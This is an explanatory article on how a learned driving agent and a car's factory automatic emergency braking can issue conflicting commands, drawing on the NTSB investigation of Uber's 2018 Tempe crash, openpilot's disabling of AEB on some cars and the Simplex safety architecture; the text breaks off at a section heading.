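# Conflicts between a learned driving agent and a car's built-in collision-avoidance system

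## Two systems that can work the same brakes

A modern car can have two software systems that can each apply the brakes. The *driving agent* is the high-level software that plans the car's path and speed. In recent designs, it is often a neural network trained on recorded driving. The *collision-avoidance system* works separately, at a lower level, and brakes or steers when it predicts an imminent collision. Its most common factory-fitted form is *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which brakes hard shortly before a predicted impact.

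For most of a journey only the driving agent has anything to command. The difficulty begins when both systems do. A *conflict* is a state in which no single motion of the car satisfies the commands or goals of both. An *override* occurs when the collision-avoidance system's command replaces or alters the agent's, and *arbitration* is the rule or component that decides which command reaches the brakes and steering. (Traffic engineers also use "conflict" for a near miss between two road users. Here both parties sit inside the same car.)

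### What each system senses and commands

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a small system that has both a learned driving agent and emergency braking, and that competed in a simulated driving contest. The agent takes in two front-camera frames 0.1 s apart, the car's own motion over the last half second, and a target point at least 25 m away along the route. It outputs an acceleration and a path curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 2.5 s. It makes a new plan every 0.5 s, and the car follows the previous plan in between. The network learned by imitation, with a training objective that measures closeness to recorded driving and has no separate penalty for collisions.

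Larger agents use far more input. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the test cars that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 had a roof-mounted lidar (a laser rangefinder) with a range of over 100 m, eight radars, eleven cameras and a detailed map of each permitted route. On those routes, the software changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself.

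AEB has a much narrower job, with no destination and no preferred speed. In *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, Mihalascu describes the usual sequence. A forward-facing camera identifies vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, a radar measures their distance and closing speed, and many cars combine the two. The system tends to warn the driver first and brake only if the driver does nothing. It may release the brakes once the danger has passed.

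The emergency module that Hiratsuka and colleagues built is very simple. An off-the-shelf image detector marks people and vehicles in the front-camera picture. The module estimates their positions on the road, keeps only those within 1.3 m of the car's planned path, and measures the gap to the nearest one. It can only slow the planned motion. It has one advantage over an AEB system designed for a human driver, because it has access to the agent's plan. The AEB system has to infer the car's path from its current motion and the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

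The two systems also act over different time spans. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars at a stationary dummy car on a Dutch test track, sometimes with AEB as the safeguard and sometimes with adaptive cruise control engaged. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, so it is a very simple driving agent. It began braking gently, at about 2 m/s², at widely varying times, in a few runs more than 3.6 s before the projected impact. AEB started later and went from its first response to more than 5 m/s² almost at once. Roughly, then, the agent deals with the next several seconds and AEB with the last one or two.

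### Why a car has both

AEB came before learned driving agents, and its designers assumed a person would be driving. In 2016 twenty carmakers pledged to fit it to at least 95% of the cars, SUVs, pickups and vans they sold in the United States. They met the last part of that pledge in 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that helped broker the deal. The standard was low, requiring a system only to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In the European Union AEB has been mandatory on newly registered cars since July 2024, as *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) notes.

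Specifications for automatic emergency braking (AEB) assume that the driver is a person, not another computer. An Indian standard from ICAT (2026), a vehicle-testing centre, follows the United Nations rule on AEB for cars. Under the Indian standard, the system warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not respond, and gives way at any time if the driver takes over "through a conscious action", such as steering or flooring the accelerator.

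iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the text of a joint ISO and SAE document from 2021, separates the two kinds of system by duration. Driving automation performs part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. AEB intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so it does not count as driving automation at all. But the same document treats crash avoidance as part of the job of any system that performs the whole driving task (Levels 3 to 5 on its scale of 0 to 5), and it also allows cars at every level to carry separate safety systems. A highly automated car can therefore end up with crash avoidance twice over, once inside the driving agent and once underneath it.

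Two systems can end up controlling the same brakes without having been designed together. Uber's test cars were Volvo XC90s with Volvo's own factory-installed AEB, to which Uber added its driving software. A similar overlap is developing in ordinary production cars. Cellina and colleagues point out that AEB now activates at higher speeds, while cruise control and its successors operate over a wider range, so there are more and more situations in which either one might brake.

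### Two measures and a worked example

*Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the obstacle is a stopped car, the closing speed is just the car's own speed v, and

time to collision = d / v

where d is the gap. The calculation assumes that nobody changes speed in the meantime.

*Required deceleration* is the constant braking needed to stop just short of the obstacle. A car that brakes at a constant rate a covers a distance of v²/(2a) before it comes to rest. Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for a gives

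required deceleration = v² / (2d)

Time to collision is how soon the car will hit an obstacle, and required deceleration is how hard it must brake to avoid doing so. They are easy to confuse because, if the obstacle is stopped and the car's speed is known, each determines the other. Required deceleration equals the car's speed divided by twice the time to collision. At a time to collision of 1.4 s, a car doing 10 m/s needs moderate braking of 3.6 m/s², but a car doing 30 m/s needs 10.7 m/s². That exceeds the limit of about 9.8 m/s² (1 g) that the NTSB gives for Uber's Volvo on an ideal surface. An AEB system that always fired at 1.4 s could therefore prevent a crash at town speeds but only reduce the impact speed on a motorway.

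The rest of the discussion uses one example. A driving agent is holding 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph), and a stopped car is in its lane 60 m ahead. The agent's car has an AEB system that triggers when time to collision falls to 1.4 s. This threshold is illustrative, and real ones vary with the manufacturer, the speed and the type of hazard. It matches the point at which Volvo's AEB would have braked in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, according to a simulation.

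| Gap to the stopped car | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.0 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 60 m (now) | 3.0 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 28 m (AEB triggers) | 1.4 s | 7.1 m/s² |

At 60 m the agent can still stop the car with firm, fairly ordinary braking. If it holds its speed, AEB triggers 1.6 s later with 28 m left, and only emergency braking can then stop the car in time. Required deceleration is inversely proportional to the gap, so it has a little more than doubled by then.

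To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores the time brakes take to respond, so these figures are minimums. A delay of 0.4 s, the value Hiratsuka and colleagues assume, would use up 8 of the last 28 m and raise the required deceleration from 7.1 to 10 m/s².

The designers' choice of trigger also matters a good deal. Hiratsuka and colleagues subtract a safety margin from the gap, equal to 2.5 m plus the distance the car closes in 0.4 s, and compute the required deceleration from what remains. Their module brakes once the result exceeds 3 m/s². In the example, the margin leaves 49.5 m of the 60 m gap, which gives 4.0 m/s². A module of their design would already be braking, having started at a gap of about 77 m. It would therefore be in conflict with the agent, while the other AEB system would not yet be.

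An agent may sometimes keep going at 20 m/s toward a stopped car. At that speed, a plan that reaches 2.5 s ahead covers 50 m, so if the car is 60 m away, the plan ends 10 m short of it and contains no collision. A well-trained network should still have learned to slow down for things beyond the end of its plan. When Hiratsuka and colleagues ran their agent in simulation without the emergency module, a front collision was the first failure in 77 of 300 runs. In 64% of those collisions, the agent's final plan contained no braking.

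### Actual and believed conflicts

Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) define conflict more exactly in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*. They wrote the definition for two cars, but it also applies to two systems in one car. Two parties with complete information, A and B, are in conflict when A could reach all its goals if B did what A asked, B could reach all its goals if A did what B asked, and no course of action reaches both sets of goals.

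In the example, the agent can keep driving at 20 m/s for three seconds if AEB does not brake, and AEB can prevent the collision if the agent lets the car slow down. The car cannot do both when the neighbouring lanes are full. But if the left lane is empty, it can steer around the obstacle at 20 m/s and achieve both goals. By this definition, the conflict then disappears, even though neither system has changed.

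Almost any driving agent is also supposed to avoid crashes, so one with an accurate picture of the scene should slow down on its own when there is a risk of a crash. If the two systems remain in conflict, it is more likely that they have different pictures of the scene than that they have different goals.

Damm and colleagues allow for this by including beliefs in their formal definition. A belief here is a system's internal estimate of its surroundings, and it can be wrong. In one of their examples, a car's radar indicates that the vehicle behind is fast while its lidar indicates that it is slow. The car looks for a manoeuvre that works in either case, such as staying in its lane until the other vehicle has passed. When the two readings belong to separate systems, there may be no component that searches for such a manoeuvre, and each system acts on its own reading.

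In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) say that a joint solution exists when a conflict is believed but not actual. Suppose the road bends left and another car has stopped on the right shoulder, straight ahead of the bend. The agent plans to follow the curve, but the AEB software extrapolates its own car's motion in a straight line, finds an obstacle on it, and brakes. The car could have held 20 m/s without crashing, so the two systems' goals were compatible even though their commands conflicted.

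Braking of this sort is a *false activation*, an intervention when no collision was coming. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) notes that a needless emergency stop interrupts the planned motion, and it presents an emergency-braking monitor for automated vehicles that uses checks over consecutive sensor scans to keep false alarms rare. *Improving AEBS Validation* adds that a false activation creates a risk where there was no immediate hazard.

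The agent can also miss a real conflict, as when it has classed the stopped car as roadside clutter. If AEB fails to register the car too, the result is a *missed activation*, in which AEB intervenes too late or not at all before a collision. The two systems' commands don't conflict and there is no override, because both systems have missed the car.

Arbitration is difficult because an actual conflict and a believed one can produce the same pair of commands, "hold speed" from the agent and "brake hard" from automatic emergency braking (AEB). An arbiter cannot tell from the commands alone which system has misread the road.

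### How the commands clash

The simplest conflict occurs when the two systems issue opposing commands. At the 28 m mark in the example, the agent requests no change of speed while AEB requests at least 7.1 m/s² of braking, and the car can carry out only one of these commands.

The two systems can conflict even when both brake. Suppose the agent registers the stopped car late and requests 3 m/s² just as AEB requests 8. The brakes could follow the larger request, the more recent one, or the one from the higher-ranking system, but someone has to write that rule beforehand. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible if they ran at the same time, partly because the brake module in Uber's Volvos had no way to assign priority between a braking command from Volvo's AEB and one from Uber's software.

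Even when two protective systems do run together, they can brake too much. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes an experiment that paired AEB with a *safety filter*, software that checks each of an agent's commands and changes only the dangerous ones. Over 20-second runs with pedestrians, AEB was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time alongside the filter, though both figures varied widely. So the filter took over much of AEB's work. But the combination also braked more and left the car further from its goal, so the pair may have been overcautious.

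A different problem arises when one system's action switches the other off. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of owner's instructions, lists a sharp turn of the steering wheel and hard acceleration among the things that stop AEB from braking. Cellina and colleagues had their test drivers steer as little as possible because the car might treat steering as a sign of an alert driver and not brake. This is sensible with a human driver, but an agent that works the same steering and accelerator could trigger the exemption by accident. If the agent swerves around a pothole, for example, the AEB software could treat the swerve as a sign of an attentive driver and fail to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. Whether this can happen in a given car depends on whether its AEB can distinguish the agent's inputs from a person's.

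Finally, an agent may keep proposing an action that the other system overrides. If the stopped car in the example were instead moving at 15 m/s, AEB would slow the agent's car to 15 m/s, the gap would stop closing, and AEB would release the brakes. The agent's target would still be 20 m/s, so it would accelerate and close the gap until AEB braked again. Engineers call this rapid alternation *chattering*.

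A delay between plans can make the conflict worse. The agent that Hiratsuka and colleagues built updates its plan only every half second, so after an emergency intervention the car is behind its planned position. Software that followed the old plan would accelerate to catch up. They prevent this by recalculating the plan's timing from the car's actual position. When AEB releases the brakes, the car holds its speed for one control step, and the agent then immediately makes a new plan. This prevents the surge caused by an outdated plan, but the agent can still repeat the same mistake in the new one.

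### Which command should prevail

Engineers have proposed four ways to handle conflicts between the driving agent and the factory collision-avoidance system. The first is to switch off the collision-avoidance system and give the agent sole command, because two systems not designed to work together may interfere with each other. The second is to let the collision-avoidance system always override the agent, because its job is narrow enough to check thoroughly and a crash is worse than a needless stop. The third is to decide priority case by case, based on how close the danger is and which system has better evidence about it. The fourth is to train the agent with the collision-avoidance system in place, so that it learns to drive in ways that seldom trigger an override.

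## The case for giving the driving agent sole command

Switching off the factory AEB whenever the driving agent is in control leaves only one system working the brakes, so two sets of commands cannot clash. The agent then has to handle every stop, including emergency ones. Uber set up its Arizona test cars this way, and at least one driving product still does so on some cars.

### Why one system might be better than two

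The agent usually has much better information than AEB, so letting AEB always override it gives the decision to the less informed system. Uber's radars reached up to 180 m, according to the NTSB's final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). When Volvo later simulated its own AEB for the investigators, the system detected a pedestrian on a collision path only at 50 m. The agent also has access to its own plan, so it would have avoided the needless stop in the earlier bend example.

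A second braking command can also spoil a good manoeuvre. Suppose the agent in the running example steers around the stopped car into an empty left lane, and AEB brakes hard halfway through. Braking and cornering share the tyres' limited grip, and they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the total as the long side. If the road allows 9 m/s² in total, braking at 8 m/s² leaves only about 4 m/s² for steering. If the agent planned its swerve without any braking, the car may no longer clear the obstacle.

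A hard stop is a safe default only when the road behind is clear, because braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car is following at 20 m/s, 20 m behind, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the agent's car slows at 2 m/s², the driver behind has plenty of time to respond. If AEB brakes at 7.1 m/s² and keeps braking, the second car hits the first at a closing speed of about 11 m/s (24 mph), even though its driver brakes just as hard. Many false activations end sooner than that, and how often they occur is a separate question.

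Uber's crash record is weak evidence about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Those rear-end collisions could suggest needless braking, but the NTSB gives no cause for them.

The argument for sole command depends on the agent being able to do everything AEB did and brake at least as hard. If it cannot, as was the case with Uber's agent, switching off AEB removes protection.

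### Why Uber switched off Volvo's AEB

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvo XC90s struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The driving agent was in control, and an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

The car's factory AEB was part of a Volvo system called City Safety, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph. City Safety worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's agent. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up. The air bags and seat belt pretensioners stayed active.

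Volvo and Uber gave the investigators two reasons for not running both systems at once, and the NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* lists them too. The first was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. A radar measures distance by timing the return of its own signal, so a second radar on the same frequency can create false echoes or mask real ones, and the companies considered such misreadings highly likely. The second was that the brake module could not rank the systems' competing commands.

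These are reasonable grounds for not running the two systems together before anyone had finished integrating them. They don't show that the agent was better at judging emergencies.

Uber had also restricted its own agent's emergency braking, for a different reason, and early accounts confused the two decisions. Engadget's *NTSB's preliminary report on Uber crash focuses on emergency braking* (2018) quotes Uber's explanation that emergency braking was off under computer control to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) gives this as the reason for disabling Volvo's AEB. A summary from the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* credits Volvo's system with recognising the emergency.

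The final report on the Uber crash distinguishes Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) from Uber's driving agent. The AEB was off, and its control module recorded no activity. Uber's agent recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact (the preliminary report gave 1.3 seconds), and Uber's own rules then held back the brakes.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The agent's sensors detected Herzberg early, 5.6 s before impact. She was about 107 m ahead of the car, in the area where two left-turn lanes begin, and the car was travelling at 44 mph, almost the 20 m/s of the running example. The NTSB used the agent's records to reconstruct what happened next.

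| Time before impact | Speed | Agent's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the left lane |
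| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; agent plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; agent detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; agent sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
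| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the agent |

Before the emergency, the agent slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors worked throughout, but the software misinterpreted their data. The agent predicted an object's movement partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It treated an unknown object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to one. As a result, the agent recorded a person walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were stationary or moving away, until she was directly in front of the car.

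This weakens the argument that the agent should have sole command because it has better information. The agent had far more data about the scene than City Safety would have had, yet it misinterpreted that data for more than four seconds. Its emergency response depended on the same classifications and predictions as its ordinary driving, so one error disabled both.

### Action suppression

The car recognized the hazard late, and Uber's emergency rules then prevented almost any response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. When the agent detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also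 take over, but the car did not alert them when the second began.

Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the agent would detect a hazard that didn't exist and make an extreme manoeuvre. Uber's worry about needless braking was therefore about its own software, and the company responded by delaying the braking.

If the hazard remained after one second, the agent would brake up to its limits when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake as hard as it could just to make a crash less severe.

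In the running example, this arrangement leaves little protection. With the stopped car 28 m ahead, the agent's car must decelerate at 7.1 m/s² to stop in time, just over Uber's limit, so the agent suppresses its braking. One second later the gap is 8 m and the required deceleration is 25 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. The agent sounds an alert, begins to slow gently, and hits the stopped car at nearly full speed.

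With a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the agent could never have braked hard after the suppression. The situation counted as an emergency only because braking within the limits could not prevent the crash, and another second of driving made the crash even harder to avoid. The agent could brake hard only if the hazard eased during that second, for example because a pedestrian had walked farther on or the software had revised its estimate.

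The limit on jerk matters as much as the delay, though it has received less attention. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s². A car doing 20 m/s then needs about 42 m to stop, instead of the 29 m or so it would need if it could brake at 7 m/s² from the start. At that speed, Uber's agent had to recognise a stationary obstacle at least 2.1 s ahead to stop for it.

At Tempe, the driving agent had 1.2 s before impact. The speeds in the NTSB's table put the car about 22 m from the point of impact at that moment, so it would have had to decelerate at roughly 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road, so a stop was barely possible in theory, but any delay in the brakes would have prevented it. Even with a delay, braking could easily have reduced the impact speed.

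How much slower the car would have been going at impact depends on Uber's braking rules. By the same figures, if Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. If Uber had also set the jerk limit at 20 m/s³, the value it later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, similarly estimated that braking over the final 1.3 s could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph and given her a better chance of surviving.

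The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression can make technical sense in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the suppression with not braking hard once a crash was unavoidable, which together removed protection when it was most needed.

Uber's answer to that objection was that the operator would intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about 6 s before the impact and up again about 1 s before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and start to respond. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. They also cited consistent research findings that people are very bad at watching an automated system for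 rare failures and become less watchful as it becomes more reliable. An operator is therefore a weak replacement for AEB, especially if the car gives no alert until 0.2 s before impact.

### What Volvo's AEB might have done

Volvo simulated the crash for the investigation with City Safety switched on. Nobody could be sure how Herzberg would have moved in relation to a braking car, so the company ran 20 variations with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the simulation, City Safety warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before impact.

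With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its path. In the actual crash, the damage was slightly toward the passenger side of the front bumper, so she had probably passed the middle of the car when it hit her, and another half second or so could have made a large difference.

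This is strong evidence that AEB would have helped, but the exact figures deserve some caution. Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, and its model assumed that the sensors would work perfectly at night on a person pushing a bicycle. Uber's sensors had also detected the woman, but the system struggled to work out what she was and where she was going. A simulation with ideal sensors leaves out much of that difficulty.

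The speeds are another reason to doubt the simulation. By interpolation, the car was doing about 43.6 mph when AEB would have started to brake, at the edge of the system's 43 mph range for pedestrians. The NTSB reports that City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian. From 43.6 mph, that would leave an impact at about 16 mph, compared with below 10 mph in the simulation. The published limits may be conservative, but they suggest that the three remaining collisions would be more serious than the simulation shows.

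Finally, the simulation represents a standard Volvo, without Uber's radars transmitting on the same frequencies as the Volvo's, which was one of the reasons for switching City Safety off. The results therefore show what Uber gave up compared with an unmodified car, but not what would have happened if Uber had left AEB on and changed nothing else.

Physical tests are consistent with the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a 2017 XC90 at the correct speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult dummy crossing the road.

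The NTSB concluded that AEB might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It criticized Uber for disabling Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities". That criticism is compatible, in principle, with giving the agent sole command. An agent that could match AEB in every emergency would not need it, but someone would have to demonstrate that it could before switching AEB off.

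### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had abandoned sole command and left City Safety's warning and braking functions on while the agent was driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, which removed the interference, and worked with Volvo on a rule that ranked simultaneous braking commands according to the circumstances.

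So the two technical obstacles that had justified switching off AEB lasted only nine months once the companies set out to remove them.

Uber also rewrote the agent's emergency rules. According to the NTSB, it shortened the action suppression period in stages, testing the effect of each change, and then removed it. The agent now braked hard even when it could only make a crash less severe. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 s instead of 1.4 s. The software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

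Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after these changes. This is directly relevant to its original fear, but the evidence is thin because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m, compared with 29 m at 45 mph, so the agent can wait until a hazard is much closer and much easier to identify before it has to brake.

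The best evidence for sole command also comes from this period. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. That would have prevented the crash without AEB, and with far gentler braking than AEB would have used.

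An agent that recognises hazards this early makes most emergency braking unnecessary. But Uber tested the new software by simulating a crash it had already studied in detail, as Volvo had done with its own system, and each company found that its system would have saved Herzberg. These results are weak evidence of how either system would handle a different unusual scene, and Uber chose to keep both the improved agent and Volvo's AEB.

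### Products that still switch off factory AEB

The clearest current example is openpilot, open-source driving software from the American company comma.ai. Owners install a small device that sends steering, accelerator and brake commands through the car's existing electronics. In *100+ million Miles driven*, the company describes the software as a neural network that learned from recorded driving, and claims it can provide much better driver assistance than the carmakers do.

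On most cars, openpilot leaves AEB on. According to comma's help page *What is openpilot?*, the software replaces adaptive cruise control on certain cars and preserves the other factory safety features, including AEB. The footnotes to *Supported Cars*, comma's list of 332 compatible models, give the exceptions. For 22 Honda and Acura entries, among them the 2018–22 Accord and the 2017–22 CR-V, turning on openpilot's experimental speed control disables Honda's entire collision-mitigation system, including AEB and the forward collision warning. On Subarus, the same option disables all of EyeSight, the carmaker's safety package, so the driver loses AEB, lane departure warning and automatic braking in reverse.

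This is an option for enthusiasts. The switch appears only in development versions of the software, so owners with the normal release keep the factory AEB.

Comma wants control of the car's speed because it plans to have a single learned model drive as people do. *openpilot 0.9.0* describes this plan, whose three parts are steering, speed control and navigation. A factory cruise control that follows its own rules interferes with that plan. Comma's reason has little to do with AEB, and the loss of AEB seems to be a side effect of how some carmakers build their electronics.

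A driving agent can end up with sole command because of how the car is wired, even if nobody chose that arrangement for safety. According to an older openpilot readme on GitHub, also titled *What is openpilot?*, owners of some Toyotas had to disconnect a component called the Driver Support Unit before openpilot could take over cruise control, and this also disabled AEB. The two functions are easier to separate on some other cars. *Supported Cars* shows openpilot controlling the speed of the 2016–18 Honda Civic with no warning about AEB.

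The experimental setup on those Hondas and Subarus uncomfortably resembles Uber's in 2018, because AEB is off and a person has to step in when the agent fails. Comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* requires a driver who is always paying attention and can retake control immediately. It also forbids the car from changing its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. That restriction is sensible because it limits the harm from a sudden mistake, but it also makes it hard for the agent to do AEB's job, since emergency braking is a sudden change. One important difference is that openpilot checks the driver's attention with a camera as the car drives. Uber's cars at Tempe also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

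It is less clear whether robotaxis give the driving agent sole command. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes backup computing and braking systems that can bring Waymo's vehicles to a safe stop if the main system fails, and several braking technologies plus independent emergency braking in Zoox's. It does not specify whether Waymo disables the AEB that came with the cars it converts. The backup brakes do not resolve this question, because they protect against component failure. In the Tempe crash, every component worked, and backup brakes would have received the same late command.

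Tesla sells a driving agent and automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the same car. According to Tesla's owner's manual, AEB turns on every time the car starts, and a driver can disable it only in Park and only for the current drive. Tesla designs both systems, an advantage Uber lacked in 2018. It can therefore choose their radar frequencies, if it uses radar at all, and decide which system has priority over the brakes before the car leaves the factory.

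## The case for letting the safety system always win

At Tempe, a single error disabled both the ordinary driving and the emergency response of Uber's agent. A separate collision-avoidance system, with its own sensors and commands that always override the agent's, would not necessarily make the same error. The case for such a system rests mainly on its size. A program that only checks whether the car is about to hit something can be small enough for engineers to prove that it does its job, which nobody can yet do for a large learned agent.

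### Why nobody can verify the agent

The obvious way to show that an agent is safe is to drive it a long way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculates how far. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once per million hours. The paper assumes that the public would want a machine to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal crash per billion hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is 30 billion miles.

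Even a clean record of that length would be weak evidence. A car that averages one fatal crash per million hours has about a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the planning software restarts the count. This is strict, because a small change rarely makes all earlier evidence worthless, but a company that retrains its agent every few months would never come close to finishing the required hours.

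Proof, the alternative to testing, doesn't work for large networks either. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note that methods for proving properties of neural networks need too much computation for networks as large as driving requires. They also cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output.

Other industries reached a similar conclusion about complex control software long ago. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) describes Canadian nuclear rules that require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems.

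### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind came from factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let plants upgrade their control software without shutting down. They describe a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped the whole process. The usual protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority, which doesn't protect against a bug that every copy shares. Majority voting also makes upgrades pointless or dangerous, because a new version has no effect on a minority of the computers, and a faulty one on the majority brings the system down.

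Their *Simplex* architecture uses two different controllers and a rule for switching between them:

- The untrusted controller is complex and performs well, but it may contain errors.
- The trusted controller is simple, and its only essential job is to keep the system out of harm.
- The switching rule gives control to the trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

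In a later account, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the switching rule rejects any command that might take the system outside the recoverable region and accepts every other command. The rule therefore never has to decide whether a command is good.

Sha uses sorting a list to illustrate the principle. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, without adding or changing any, and a small verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Driving is harder because there is no finished answer to check, so the switching rule has to predict the state that a command will lead to.

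Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Sha also cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its backup derives from the much older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the backup can handle. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a paper by Sha, Foo concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than how different the two controllers are.

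In a car, the driving agent is the untrusted controller, automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the trusted one, and the AEB trigger is the switching rule. But letting factory AEB always override the agent usually doesn't amount to Simplex, for two reasons.

First, Sha requires proof that the untrusted part of a system cannot corrupt the trusted part. On a Tesla, a driver's steering or acceleration can stop automatic emergency braking (AEB). If the agent's inputs can do the same, the agent can disable the system meant to override it.

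Second, the switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still succeed. In the running example, AEB triggers at 28 m, which is too late to stop on most roads if the brakes take 0.4 s to respond. To stop at 7.1 m/s² despite that delay, the system would have to trigger at 36 m. An AEB maker can accept the later trigger because a slower crash is still a benefit, but a Simplex guarantee requires preventing the crash. A system that provides this guarantee therefore has to intervene earlier than ordinary AEB and will override the agent more often.

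### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

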